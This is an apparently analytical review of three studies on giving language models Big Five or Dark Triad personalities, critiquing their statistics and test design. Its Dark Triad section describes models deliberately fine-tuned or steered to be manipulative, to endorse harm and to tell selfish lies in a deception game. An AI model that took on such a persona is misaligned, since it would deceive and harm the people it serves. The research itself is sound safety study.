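The paper calls this quantity a variance in one place and a standard deviation in another, and the size of the effect depends on which is correct. If 1.86 and 1.40 are variances, the standard deviation fell by only 13%. If they are standard deviations, the variance fell by 43%.

Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more reliable subjects for personality tests. LuxProvide's *Can Large Language Models Mimic Human Personality?*, a project page from the supercomputing centre that ran some of the training, likewise describes the result as answers that vary less when the prompt changes. But the spread is measured across target profiles, and answers to different profiles should differ. A model that matched every profile perfectly would answer an extraversion item with 5 for the sixteen extraverted profiles and 1 for the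 sixteen introverted ones. That gives a standard deviation of 2, the largest possible on a five-point scale. A smaller spread could therefore mean either less noise or that the profile has less effect on the answers. Holding the profile fixed and varying the wording would distinguish the two. The paper's closest test compares the three formats for GPT-3.5 with one profile, high on all five traits.

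If the noise did fall, that would be useful, since Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that questionnaire answers stay unstable even in larger models. But it would be evidence of reliability, not validity, because a model that answers 4 to every item in every format is perfectly consistent and has no particular personality.

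Other work has found the same separation. Serapio-García and colleagues rated the reliability of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as excellent, even though its scores for different traits overlapped heavily. *The Personality Illusion* reports that instruction tuning and similar training stabilize models' self-reports, but that these self-reports don't reliably predict the models' behaviour. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models scored people from interview transcripts, and their scores were highly consistent but agreed poorly with the people's validated test scores.

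### At most three profiles in 32

The second result is the count of profiles with all five traits correct. Adding up the figures that Rajput and colleagues give for each model produces these totals:

| Training | Models | Exact matches in total | Average per model, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| Supervised, essays | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| DPO, essays | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| ORPO, essays | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |
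| Supervised, essays and items | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| DPO, essays and items | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| ORPO, essays and items | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |

Random guessing gets each profile right with probability 1/32, so it averages one match per model. The best score in the table's data is 3, or 9.38%, which Rajput and colleagues call barely an improvement on chance. Even that is generous. The probability that guessing produces 3 or more matches is

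P(3 or more) = 1 − (31/32)³² − (31/32)³¹ − (496/1024) × (31/32)³⁰ ≈ 1 − .362 − .374 − .187 = .077

or about 8%. With 31 combinations of model and training, two or three of them should reach 3 by luck alone, and only one did. It was Gemma-7B with no fine-tuning at all. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its score to 2, and preference training lowered it to 1.

A model could also score exactly 1 without guessing, by ignoring the prompt and producing the same five scores every time. It would then match one of the 32 profiles and miss the other 31. Of the 26 fine-tuned versions, 15 scored exactly 1, compared with about 10 expected from guessing. Some of these 15 may well have a fixed profile, but the count is only weak evidence of this because the versions share base models and test prompts.

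Rajput and colleagues repeated the experiment with "uncensored" versions of three models, in case safety training was blocking unpleasant traits. They found no clear advantage. Uncensored Llama-3.1-8B reached 3 matches after supervised fine-tuning, but the same model without fine-tuning scored 1 in one half of their table and 3 in the other. Training can't explain that difference, so a gap of two matches is probably not meaningful.

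### Why single traits can look fine

If a model gets each trait right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right with probability p⁵. An accuracy of 60% per trait gives an average of 2.5 matches out of 32 profiles, 70% gives 5.4 and 80% gives 10.5. A model with 70% accuracy on each trait therefore beats the coin-flip baseline of 50% but gets about five out of six profiles wrong. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) found a similar unevenness in prompted models, some of which handled particular traits well, such as extraversion for the GPT models, but none of which was consistent across all five.

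Multiplying per-trait accuracies doesn't fully explain these low scores, though. Rajput and colleagues cite accuracies of 60 to 80% per trait for simple text classifiers and say that their single-trait results came close to previous reports. The fine-tuned models averaged 1.2 matches, which corresponds to about 52% accuracy per trait if errors are independent. Either typical accuracy was well below 60%, or the errors were spread so evenly that nearly every profile contained at least one.

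The cut-off at 3.0 may be part of the explanation. Imagine a model that scores 3.4 on conscientiousness when told to be low and 4.6 when told to be high. It responds by more than a point, but it counts as high both times. If every trait behaved like this, always landing on one side of the cut-off, the model would match a single profile, exactly like a model that ignored the prompt. A count of matches can't tell these two models apart. (*FATE-5* uses numerical targets, which avoids the problem.)

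Exact matching is also a strict test by human standards. Rajput and colleagues defend it by citing how closely people's scores correlate when they retake the IPIP-NEO, but high correlations don't guarantee identical labels. If two normally distributed scores correlate at .82, about the middle of the range for Johnson's two inventories, and the cut-off is the median, they fall on the same side with probability 1/2 + arcsin(.82)/π, or 81%. The labels for five unrelated traits would then all match only about a third of the time. A model with an extreme target should do better than that, since its scores shouldn't be near the middle, but 32 out of 32 is not the natural benchmark.

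Whole-profile recovery is still useful because it exposes a model that can't vary its traits separately, but the same 32 profiles would support a much more informative analysis. Each trait is high in sixteen profiles and low in the other sixteen, and each half contains every combination of the other four traits once. So the average agreeableness score over the sixteen extraverted profiles, minus the average over the sixteen introverted ones, gives the spillover from extraversion to agreeableness, and the effects of the other targets cancel out. Repeating this for every pairing of target and score gives a five-by-five table, which would show whether the traits failed to move, moved together, or moved in the right direction but stayed on the wrong side of 3.0.

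### Putting half the questionnaire into the training

In one condition, which should have made the test easier, Rajput and colleagues used about half of the IPIP-NEO items in training and tested on the rest. For each essay they generated two sets of answers to the training items, one ideal for the writer's profile and one random except that its averages matched the profile. This doubled the supervised training set from 1,652 examples to 3,304.

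Adding questionnaire items to the essay training didn't help. The thirteen versions trained on essays alone had 15 exact matches in total, and the thirteen also trained on questionnaire items had 16. This looks like a striking failure to generalize, because the test items were so similar to the training items.

The arrangement of the examples suggests a simpler explanation. The questionnaire answers were in the prompt and the reply was still the student's essay, so the model practised writing essays to match completed questionnaires. The test instead gave it a profile and asked it to complete the questionnaire. The result is therefore weak evidence about training a model to answer questionnaire items, which did carry over to other tests in an experiment on the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy).

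### A test that untuned models also fail

Rajput and colleagues attribute the failure to the essays, which they think lack the cues needed for faithful personality expression. But that doesn't explain why the untuned models, which were never given the essays, do just as badly. Those models only had to follow a prompt that named the profile.

Such prompts worked much better in *PersonaLLM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 and an earlier version of GPT-3.5 the same 32 high-and-low profiles, described in words such as "introverted" and "agreeable". On the BFI, the differences between GPT-3.5's high and low groups ranged from 1.56 standard deviations on conscientiousness to 7.81 on extraversion. By a rough calculation, differences of that size should put more than half the profiles on the right side for all five traits, if the cut-off is midway between the groups.

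The evidence on GPT-3.5 is mixed, however. Serapio-García and colleagues also set all five traits at once, to extremely high or extremely low, and rated GPT-3.5's control no better than neutral. Model size made a large difference in their experiment. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average, while Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness rose only from 2.88 to 3.52, and two 7-billion-weight models failed to separate high from low. Four of the five models in the essay experiment have 8 billion weights or fewer, so they may have been too weak to follow five instructions at once.

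The answer format is another possible cause. All the exact-match results use the numbered format, in which 1 means "Very much like me" and 5 means "Not like me at all", the reverse of most inventories. A model that followed the usual order would describe the opposite of its target, and one that did so occasionally would score closer to the middle. Rajput and colleagues settled on this format because they judged that format hardly mattered after fine-tuning, but similar spreads across formats don't establish that the answers were the same.

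A positive control would help decide between these explanations. If a strong model given the same prompt recovered most of the profiles, the test would be sound, and the small models or the essays would be the more likely problem. LuxProvide describes a second phase of the project, still under way, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. This phase would at least move beyond GPT-3.5-era models, which are now very old.

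Rajput and colleagues trained each version only once, so the difference between any two cells could be due to chance. The overall null result is more reliable. If fine-tuning had raised the average to even 2 matches, the 26 versions would have had about 52 in total, but they had 31. So this training probably gave these models no useful control over the whole profile on this questionnaire. The experiment doesn't establish the broader claim that free-form essays can't teach a personality.

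Some of that evidence would have cost little to collect. The models learned to write essays, so their essays are the first place to look for an effect, but nobody rated those essays for personality. Rajput and colleagues skipped human ratings because of the cost and because the questionnaire results were already negative. But a negative questionnaire result could mean either that the training changed nothing or that it changed the models' writing without changing their questionnaire answers.

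## Dark Triad training: from questionnaire items to other tests

In the essay experiment, questionnaire answers appeared only in the prompts, so the models were never trained to give them. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained models on the answers themselves, then tested them on a different questionnaire and on other kinds of task. They wanted to create "model organisms", models deliberately given a harmful tendency so that researchers can study it. Scores changed on almost every test, which is good evidence of convergence. It is much less clear that training on each of the three traits had a different effect.

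### Three traits with a shared core

The Dark Triad is a set of three traits that psychologists study in the general population, at levels below a clinical disorder:

- Narcissism: grandiosity, self-absorption and a sense of entitlement.
- Machiavellianism: calculated manipulation and the belief that the ends justify the means.
- Psychopathy: a lack of empathy, combined with impulsive antisocial behaviour.

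People with one dark trait are likely to have others, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'*. *Dark Factor of Personality* treats this overlap as a separate disposition, called D, by analogy with general intelligence. In this account, each dark trait is D plus something specific to that trait, such as the assertive side of extraversion in narcissism or a lack of restraint in psychopathy.

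The shared core complicates the discriminant test. The theory predicts some spillover from narcissism training to psychopathy, so researchers must decide how much is too much.

### The training and the tests

For each trait, Lulla and colleagues took the statements of one or two validated scales and paired each statement with the most extreme answer in the direction of the trait. The Machiavellianism set had 36 statements, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set 64, although OpenAI's usage rules excluded 20 of the psychopathy statements from the GPT models' training. The researchers adjusted some statements so that half the answers expressed agreement and half disagreement, which kept the models from just learning to agree. A combined "dark" set covered all three traits.

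They also made four "light" sets, which paired the same statements with the opposite answers. This gave eight trained versions of each of seven base models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, and Llama 3.3 70B.

The main test was the Short Dark Triad (SD3), a questionnaire with nine items per trait. The others were a 36-item empathy questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas and a six-round deception game. Lulla and colleagues had given all of these to 318 people in a separate study. That study also included gambling and risk-taking games, which they left out for the models because those games depend on feedback from turn to turn. Each model took the tests five times.

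These are the average SD3 scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the change from the untrained models in brackets:

| Trained on | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 (+1.49) | 3.60 (+0.95) | 3.86 (+1.70) |
| Narcissism | 3.81 (+1.08) | 3.69 (+1.04) | 3.36 (+1.20) |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 (+1.23) | 3.44 (+0.79) | 3.58 (+1.42) |
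| All three | 3.99 (+1.26) | 3.76 (+1.11) | 3.57 (+1.41) |

These changes are large for so little training material, but they were uneven. After psychopathy training, the psychopathy scores had a standard deviation of 1.27 on a scale only four points long, so either the base models responded very differently from one another or the same model gave different answers from run to run.

The light models averaged 1.89 over the whole SD3, and the four dark versions averaged 3.74. The comparison is a valuable control because both groups saw the same statements in the same format, so the difference must come from the direction of the answers. Half the difference, 0.92 points, estimates the effect of that direction. The drift is harder to estimate because the paper gives the untrained models' overall average as 2.73, while their three trait scores average 2.51. The drift is about 0.1 points upward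 if the first figure is right and about 0.3 if the second is. Some of it may arise because the starting scores had less room to fall than to rise.

Lulla and colleagues report effect sizes as partial η², the share of the variation in scores that the type of training accounts for. For the SD3, it was .68 for Machiavellianism, .64 for narcissism and .52 for psychopathy. These figures cover nine groups of models, including the light ones, so they partly reflect the difference between dark and light training rather than the effect of dark training alone. The analysis also counts repeated runs of the same model as independent results, which makes its p-values too small.

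### How far the tests are from the training

Lulla and colleagues stress that the SD3 shares no items with the training scales. No item is repeated word for word, but at least four of the nine SD3 narcissism items closely paraphrase training statements, including the ones about being the centre of attention and about compliments. One psychopathy item, about casual sex, also closely resembles a training statement. The SD3 is therefore a stricter test than a reworded questionnaire but a less strict one than a new questionnaire.

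Memory for similar wording still explains the results poorly, and something broader must have carried over. If the paraphrases were responsible, narcissism training should have transferred best to its own scale, but it transferred worst (+1.04, against +1.49 and +1.42 for the other two traits). Machiavellianism training also raised psychopathy by 1.70 points, even though few of the training statements resemble the SD3's psychopathy items.

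The other tests are less similar to the training material. A dilemma is congruent if the harmful act is wrong by any ordinary standard, and incongruent if the act serves a greater good. In the deception game, the model knows the payoffs and sends a message to a player who doesn't. Affective dissonance means enjoying other people's suffering, and a lower score here indicates more enjoyment. The η² values again cover all nine groups.

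| Measure | Untrained | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 | .33 |
| Affective dissonance (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 | .45 |
| Harm endorsed, congruent | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | .39 |
| Harm endorsed, incongruent | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | .52 |
| Selfish lies, out of 3 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | .32 |
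| Helpful honesty, out of 3 | 2.41 | 2.23 | 1.81 | 2.02 | .05 |

Every measure except cognitive empathy moved in the dark direction. This supports convergent validity, but the methods are less varied than they appear from the list of tests. Of the 89 questions each model answered, 63 were questionnaire statements and 26 described a situation and asked the model to choose between two options. None required the model to write anything, bargain with anyone or carry out an action over several steps. All 89 asked for stated choices, much like the answers the models learned to give in training.

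Poor instruction-following could account for some of the change too. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models overfitted to short answers and became worse at following instructions. A model that fails to follow a two-option question answers at random and ends up near 50%. In congruent dilemmas, harm endorsement rose from 22% to between 40% and 54%. In the deception game, selfish lies rose to between 1.43 and 1.62 out of three, and honesty fell towards 1.5, the score that random answers would produce. Only the incongruent dilemmas moved away from 50%, to around 70%. Random answers can't explain that result, or SD3 scores well above the midpoint, but they could explain most of the change in the deception game.

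### Three traits or one shift

All three traits fail the discriminant test when the SD3 table is read as a before-and-after matrix. Training on Machiavellianism or narcissism raised psychopathy more than the target trait. Training on psychopathy raised psychopathy more than the other two traits, but training on Machiavellianism raised psychopathy even more than training on psychopathy did.

Differences between the scales and between the training sets could explain some of this pattern. The untrained models scored lowest on psychopathy, so it had the most room to rise, and Machiavellianism training may have been the strongest of the three. Comparing the average rise in targeted and untargeted traits removes both problems, because each training set and each scale counts once in the targeted average and twice in the untargeted one. The target traits rose by 1.32 points on average, and the untargeted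 dark traits rose by 1.16. Only about 0.16 points, or an eighth of the rise in the target traits, depended on which trait the researchers had chosen.

People's scores don't overlap nearly that much. Among 230 adults who filled in the SD3 and three of the four scales used in the training, SD3 narcissism correlated at .70 with the older narcissism scale but only .15 with the older Machiavellianism scale. In the models, training on Machiavellianism raised narcissism by 0.95 points, almost as much as training on narcissism did. A correlation across people and a training effect are different quantities, but to explain that increase, the shared core would have to be far stronger in these models than in people.

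Lulla and colleagues interpret the pattern differently. All four dark versions scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever their target, and they suggest this may be a default strategic profile in language models. They also note that Machiavellianism and psychopathy were closer to each other than to narcissism in their human sample. The models' raw scores provide little evidence about this, since the untrained models already scored highest on Machiavellianism.

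Their stronger argument is that each trained trait reproduced its own human pattern on the other tests. The match is poor for Machiavellianism. In people, the trait was linked to endorsing harm in incongruent dilemmas (a standardized regression weight of .13) and hardly at all in congruent ones (.01). Machiavellian models changed more in the congruent dilemmas, by 32 percentage points against 22. They became more willing to endorse harm that achieves nothing, which isn't very strategic behavior. In people, psychopathy had the strongest link with affective dissonance of the three traits, but among the models, the Machiavellian ones had the most extreme dissonance scores.

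Narcissism matched the human pattern better. Narcissistic models claimed more skill at reading other people's feelings (cognitive empathy), as did more narcissistic people in the human sample. They also told the most selfish lies, again as in people, though the differences between models were small. However, the human benchmark is shaky here, because the regression for narcissism had a cross-validated R² of −.09, meaning it predicted new people's scores worse than guessing the average for everyone. The rise in cognitive empathy is still the best evidence in the experiment that one of the traits remained distinct from the others.

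Models with only a general shift, and no separate traits, would pass most of these tests. Suppose that every training set taught the same rule, to answer as a nasty person would. Each of the three models would score higher on its target trait, and a researcher who checked only those scores would count three successes. Empathy would also fall, and harm endorsement and lying would rise, because the models would apply the same rule to those tests. Adding more tests of bad character would only make the evidence look stronger. To separate the traits, a study needs measures on which they should differ.

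### What generalized

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models generalized rather than memorized, and that the training activated dark personas already latent in them. They are probably right about memorization, and the spillover between traits is some of the best evidence, since a model that had only memorized its answers should not become more psychopathic after Machiavellianism training. But the same spillover makes it hard to say that the training induced three distinct traits.

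The most plausible alternative is that the models learned to play one unpleasant character when answering questions. This is more plausible because the training examples included an instruction describing the model as a simulator of personality profiles for research. Han and colleagues also found that models are good at recognizing which trait an item measures, so a model playing a villain can answer in character on a questionnaire it has never seen. This is also a form of generalization, but it doesn't require the character to persist when the model is writing emails or doing a job.

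A later experiment gives this reading some support. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B without changing its weights. In one condition, they told the model that it was a deeply Machiavellian person. Its SD3 score rose from 2.56 to 4.66, higher than any trained version's average. Its score on 12 short scenarios about exploitation, callousness and similar behaviour rose from 1.38 to 4.83 out of 5. So a role described in a few sentences is enough to produce both the questionnaire result and the matching choices.

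In other conditions, Berg and Lulla strengthened selected features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that roughly correspond to concepts. Strengthening features found by searching for labels such as "narcissistic" raised the SD3 score to 2.96 but left the scenario score at 1.33, about where it had started. Because a questionnaire score can rise without a change in what a model says it would do, the agreement between tests in the fine-tuned models is more informative.

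Strengthening the features that Berg and Lulla found by comparing dark and kind replies raised both scores, to 3.31 and 2.15. On the SD3, psychopathy rose by 1.35 points, Machiavellianism by 0.56 and narcissism by 0.36. When they weakened the same features, Machiavellianism and psychopathy fell slightly while narcissism rose. They conclude that antisocial tendencies in this model consist of separable components, not a single factor. The results suggest that narcissism can change separately from the other two traits, but they come from one model, with five runs per condition. The components also don't match the Dark Triad traits. The three features had labels about manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences, and Berg and Lulla didn't test them one at a time on the SD3.

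Their deception results also cast doubt on the game that both experiments used. The model gave identical answers in the game under every condition, even when it was prompted to act as a Machiavellian. Berg and Lulla interpret this as deception working separately from exploitation, perhaps because safety training protects against it. But the model kept sending the same message after they swapped the payoffs, so its answers may not have depended on the payoffs. The two deception items among the 12 scenarios can register deception in this model, which the game apparently can't. Their scores stayed at the minimum of 1 when Berg and Lulla strengthened the features, but must have risen under the Machiavellian prompt, because an average of 4.83 is impossible with two items at 1.

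Lulla and colleagues' 56 models could be used for a better discriminant test with little extra work. If narcissism training does more than make a model nasty, it should also raise the assertive side of extraversion on a Big Five inventory. Psychopathy training should raise impulsiveness, but Machiavellianism training should not. A control group trained in the same format on a harmless trait would show how much of the change comes from learning to give extreme answers in character. It would also show whether training on a harmless trait affects other traits, and a later experiment with 24 traits examines how far benign and malevolent traits affect each other.

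## FATE-5: held-out questionnaires and rated dialogues on the same models

*FATE-5*, an October 2026 paper by Gunhee Cho, Hongyeob Kim and Yun-Gyung Cheong of Sungkyunkwan University, tested the same models with questionnaires and with conversations, which language models and people then rated. Rajput and colleagues never rated the essays their models wrote, and Lulla and colleagues' tests didn't require any writing. The *FATE-5* models were meant to match a target number from 0 to 100 for each Big Five trait while still sounding natural.

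### Two stages of training

The first stage freezes the language model's weights and trains only a small network, called the encoder, which turns the five target numbers into a soft prompt of 64 vectors. This training uses two kinds of material.

One training set contains about 46,000 examples of dialogue. Roughly 30,000 come from BIG5-CHAT, a dataset of dialogues in which each speaker is high or low on one trait, and 16,000 are Reddit comments by users whose Big Five scores are known. The encoder learns to produce soft prompts that make the actual reply more probable.

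The other is questionnaire answers, from the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120. Nobody has filled in these questionnaires for every possible set of targets, so Cho, Kim and Cheong calculated the answers by running the scoring backwards. Take a conscientiousness target of 80 and the BFI item "Tends to be lazy", which is reverse-keyed. Dividing the target by 100 gives p = 0.8. On a five-point scale the answer is

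round(5 − 4 × 0.8) = round(1.8) = 2

or "disagree a little". For a positively keyed item such as "Does a thorough job", it is round(1 + 4 × 0.8) = round(4.2) = 4. Reversing the 2 also gives 4, so the items agree, and an average of 4 converts back to 100 × (4 − 1) / 4 = 75. The target was 80, and rounding has lost five points. Any target between 62.5 and 87.5 produces the same answers.

In these calculated answers, every item of a trait gets the same level, whereas a person with a conscientiousness score of 75 might be tidy but slow to start work. The encoder can therefore learn a simple rule: identify which trait an item measures and in which direction, then answer at the target level.

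The second stage was meant to make the conversations more natural. The encoder was frozen too, and DPO trained a LoRA adapter. For each of 200 random profiles, the model wrote five candidate replies on one of ten conversation topics. A judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave each reply a naturalness score and estimated the speaker's five traits. The reward was the naturalness score minus the error in the estimated profile, and the replies with the highest and lowest rewards formed a preference pair.

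Suppose one reply scores 75 for naturalness with a profile error of 30, and another scores 50 with an error of 10. Their rewards are 45 and 40, so the first reply gets the higher reward despite expressing the profile less accurately. The judge's naturalness ratings came in steps of 25, so one step outweighs a fairly large error in the traits.

### How far the questionnaires were held out

Cho, Kim and Cheong tested the models with the TIPI and the BFI-2. They write that these inventories never appear in training, so the results measure "transfer to unseen items and formats rather than memorized answers". The inventories do differ from those used in training, but many of the items are the same.

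The BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI. Soto and John label 18 of its 60 items as original, 14 as revised and 28 as new. One of the revised items, "Is curious about many different things", has the same wording in *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*. So 19 of the 60 test items are identical to training items, and 13 more are edited versions, such as "Starts arguments with others" for "Starts quarrels with others". Going by the number of training steps, the encoder saw each BFI item more than 200 times on average.

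Some of the new items may be familiar too, because Soto and John built them partly from the IPIP, which also supplied the other training questionnaire. *The IPIP-NEO-60*, by Maples, Williamson and colleagues, presents a short form from the same pool that includes "Leave a mess in my room" and "Have difficulty starting tasks". The BFI-2 has "Leaves a mess, doesn't clean up" and "Has difficulty getting started on tasks".

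The TIPI repeats no BFI item exactly, but six of its ten adjective pairs share a distinctive word with a BFI item. The pairs "Reserved, quiet", "Disorganized, careless" and "Calm, emotionally stable" consist entirely of BFI vocabulary. The wording overlaps because the TIPI drew partly on the BFI's adjectives, according to the assessment publisher NovoPsych.

About a third of the BFI-2 therefore fails even the most lenient standard for a held-out test, that its wording differ from the training items. The format changed more. Training always used a five-point scale with single-digit answers, while the TIPI has a seven-point scale and part of the testing put the items in conversational language.

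### Correlation and calibration error

The questionnaire test had two parts. In the first, Cho, Kim and Cheong moved one trait's target from 0 to 100, held the other four at 50 and correlated the target with the resulting score. In the second, they drew 25 random profiles and measured how far the resulting scores were from the targets. They report this distance as a root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

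| Model with FATE-5 training | Correlation, single digit | Correlation, conversational | Profile error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | .99 | .99 | 10.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | .99 | .99 | 8.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | .97 | .98 | 12.4 |

A model that always scores 50 provides a baseline for the profile error. If targets are spread evenly between 0 and 100, their mean is 50, so this model's root-mean-square error equals their standard deviation, 100/√12 = 28.9. FATE-5 reduces this error by more than half on all three models.

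Gemma's root-mean-square error of 8.9 can't easily go much lower, because the training answers are rounded. A model that followed the five-point rule perfectly would still miss by up to 12.5 points, with a root-mean-square error of 25/√12 = 7.2.

The correlations are weaker evidence, though they look more impressive. A model that had memorized the 19 repeated items and answered "neutral" to the other 41 would still show a correlation close to 1, because its scores would rise steadily with the targets. For extraversion, five of the twelve items are repeats, so raising the target from 50 to 100 would raise the score only from 50 to about 71.

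But its profile error would be about 20. Even if the model had also learned the 13 edited items, the error would be about 13.5, ignoring rounding. Llama's 10.5 and Gemma's 8.9 are clearly lower, so these models probably gave suitable answers to new items too. This is less certain for OLMo, whose error of 12.4 is closer to 13.5. The argument would be more precise if the paper reported the two inventories separately instead of combining them in one figure.

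A baseline can also correlate well with the requested scores and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its measured scores don't match the requested ones. On Llama-3-8B, writing the target scores in the prompt gave a correlation of .93 in the conversational format but a profile error of 20.7. If all of that error came from scores bunching around the midpoint, they would move only 28% as far from it as they should, and a request for 100 would produce about 64.

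Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, had already tested prompts on questionnaires. They varied one trait at a time in steps of ten and found correlations mostly above .85 on the BFI and IPIP-NEO-120, though openness on Llama-3-8B reached only .49 with the simplest prompt.

The comparison of calibration errors is unfair to the trained baselines, because they were trained only on the dialogues and not on questionnaires. A target of 80 means an average answer of 4.2 only under the paper's own conversion, and most of the training of FATE-5's encoder used that conversion. The baselines could have expressed the traits well and still had no way to learn which number to give.

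### Rated conversations

The conversation test is simpler and relies less on an arbitrary scale. Two copies of a model, each with its own random profile, talked for ten turns about a topic chosen to bring out one trait. For agreeableness, the topics were a disagreement with a friend and helping a stranger. Three LLM judges then decided which speaker showed more of the chosen trait, so guessing would be right half the time.

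The judges were right for 75.3% of answers on Llama-3-8B, 76.3% on Gemma-2-9B and 72.7% on OLMo-2-13B. All three judges were different from the one used in training, but the preference training used the same ten topics.

An accuracy of 75% is better than it may sound, because the two speakers weren't chosen to be far apart. In 19% of random pairs, the targets differ by less than ten points, and even a good judge will often get those wrong. If we treat the target and the judge's impression as normally distributed, an accuracy of A corresponds to a correlation of sin(π × (A − 1/2)). This gives correlations of about .65 to .74 for the three models. Soto and John found an average correlation of .56 between people's BFI-2 scores and ratings by someone who knew them well. But FATE-5's targets covered the whole scale evenly, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

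People also rated the conversations, but only those from Llama-3-8B. They saw a description such as "outgoing, talkative and energetic", without the name of the trait or the training method. Excluding "I don't know" answers, they chose the right speaker 78.7% of the time. This is a useful check because human raters don't share a language model's training.

Fifty-nine people gave 984 ratings, but FATE-5 contributed only ten conversations, one for each topic. As with repeated answers from one model, more ratings of the same ten conversations add little information. The standard error could be as large as 13 percentage points, so FATE-5's lead over the best baseline, 78.7% against 78.5%, is not evidence that it is better.

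Cho, Kim and Cheong justify using LLM judges on the other two models by citing a correlation of .84 between human and LLM ratings of naturalness across 50 conversations. The validation needs a correlation for trait ratings, which they don't report. Even for naturalness, part of the agreement may come from one method whose text was so odd that any judge would rate it low.

### Where questionnaires and dialogues disagree

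The baselines provide the clearest evidence that the two kinds of test can give different results. There were four of them:

- Prompting puts the five target numbers in the prompt, with no training.
- Steering adds a direction for each trait to the model's internal activity while it writes.
- PsychAdapter trains a small network that adds a vector at each of the middle layers. Its creators have evaluated it separately on generated text.
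- DPG trains a network that turns the profile into a LoRA correction.

These are the results on Llama-3-8B:

| Method | Dialogue accuracy, LLM judges | Dialogue accuracy, people | Correlation, single digit | Correlation, conversational | Naturalness, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 63.7% | 73.3% | .78 | .93 | 39.4 |
| Steering | 77.3% | 78.5% | .15 | .45 | 2.6 |
| PsychAdapter | 77.0% | 71.2% | −.10 | .67 | 14.7 |
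| DPG | 66.7% | 69.9% | .20 | .74 | 33.8 |
| FATE-5 | 75.3% | 78.7% | .99 | .99 | 43.0 |

LLM judges rate PsychAdapter among the best methods in conversation. On the single-digit questionnaire, its scores have essentially no correlation with the targets (−.10). Asking the same questions in conversational language raises the correlation to .67, so the questionnaire result also depends heavily on how the researcher asks. A researcher who used only the single-digit questionnaire would have concluded that PsychAdapter doesn't work, while one who used only LLM-rated dialogues would have ranked it near the top.

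The order of the four methods other than FATE-5 in the LLM-rated dialogues is the exact reverse of their order on the conversational questionnaire. This pattern doesn't hold on the other models, so we can't conclude from it that describing a trait and showing it are somehow opposed. On OLMo-2-13B, steering ranks first on both tests and prompting ranks last on both.

The most likely explanation for PsychAdapter's low score is that its training contained dialogue but no questionnaires, and the vectors it adds are strong enough to make the text unnatural. They may also disrupt the model's ability to read an item and reply with a suitable digit. If so, the questionnaire is a poor test of this model, and the low correlation is weak evidence about the trait. The very low naturalness scores also weaken the dialogue result, because a crude caricature of extraversion is easy to identify, but a user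 might reasonably not call it an extraverted personality.

Cho, Kim and Cheong rebuilt the three other trained or steered methods because no official version did quite this task. The figures therefore apply to the rebuilt versions, and not necessarily to the original PsychAdapter.

FATE-5 is the only method that does well on both tests, but it is also the only one that was trained on questionnaires and had preference training on the conversation topics. Adding the questionnaire training to PsychAdapter would have shown whether the advantage comes from the encoder or from that training.

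### What the questionnaire training did to the dialogues

Cho, Kim and Cheong also removed or replaced one part of the procedure at a time on Llama-3-8B, and scored the resulting versions only on the dialogues.

| Version | Trait accuracy | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Full FATE-5 | 75.3% | 43.0 |
| No questionnaire training | 51.3% | 34.2 |
| No DPO | 71.3% | 37.5 |
| Supervised training in place of DPO | 69.7% | 41.3 |
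| Numbers in the prompt, with DPO | 60.0% | 48.8 |
| Numbers in the prompt, no DPO | 69.0% | 46.2 |
| DPO on naturalness only | 62.7% | 19.4 |
| DPO with double weight on traits | 78.7% | 32.5 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Each version had 100 conversations, so an accuracy near 75% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Two ordinary prompts containing the target numbers (the prompting baseline and the one in this table) differ by more than 5 points. Naturalness was low after "naturalness only" training because, without the trait term, so many candidate replies tied that only 37 usable preference pairs remained, compared with 198.

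The fall from 75.3% to 51.3% is too large for the choice of conversations to explain. When the models had no questionnaire training, the judges could no longer tell which speaker was supposed to have more of the trait.

Training on questionnaire items improved the model's performance in conversation, which is a very different task. If the model had learned only which digits to print, its conversations would not have improved. They probably did because the same 64 vectors control both tasks. The dialogue examples give only a weak and noisy indication of how a target of 80 should sound, while the questionnaire answers specify quite precisely what it means. Once the encoder produces clearly different vectors for 20 and 80, the frozen model can use that difference in conversation too.

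This result is stronger evidence of convergent validity than the transfer in the Dark Triad experiment, where the other tests were also questions with fixed answers. The TIPI and BFI-2 results are less valuable, because questionnaires given to a model trained this way mostly check whether the training worked, so most of the evidence has to come from the dialogues.

In the ablation, this encoder failed without questionnaire items. That doesn't show that models in general need questionnaires to learn a trait, since PsychAdapter reached 77.0% after training on the same dialogues and no questionnaire items. Cho, Kim and Cheong used a single random seed throughout, so the encoder may have failed because of an unlucky run, though that isn't very likely with a gap of 24 points.

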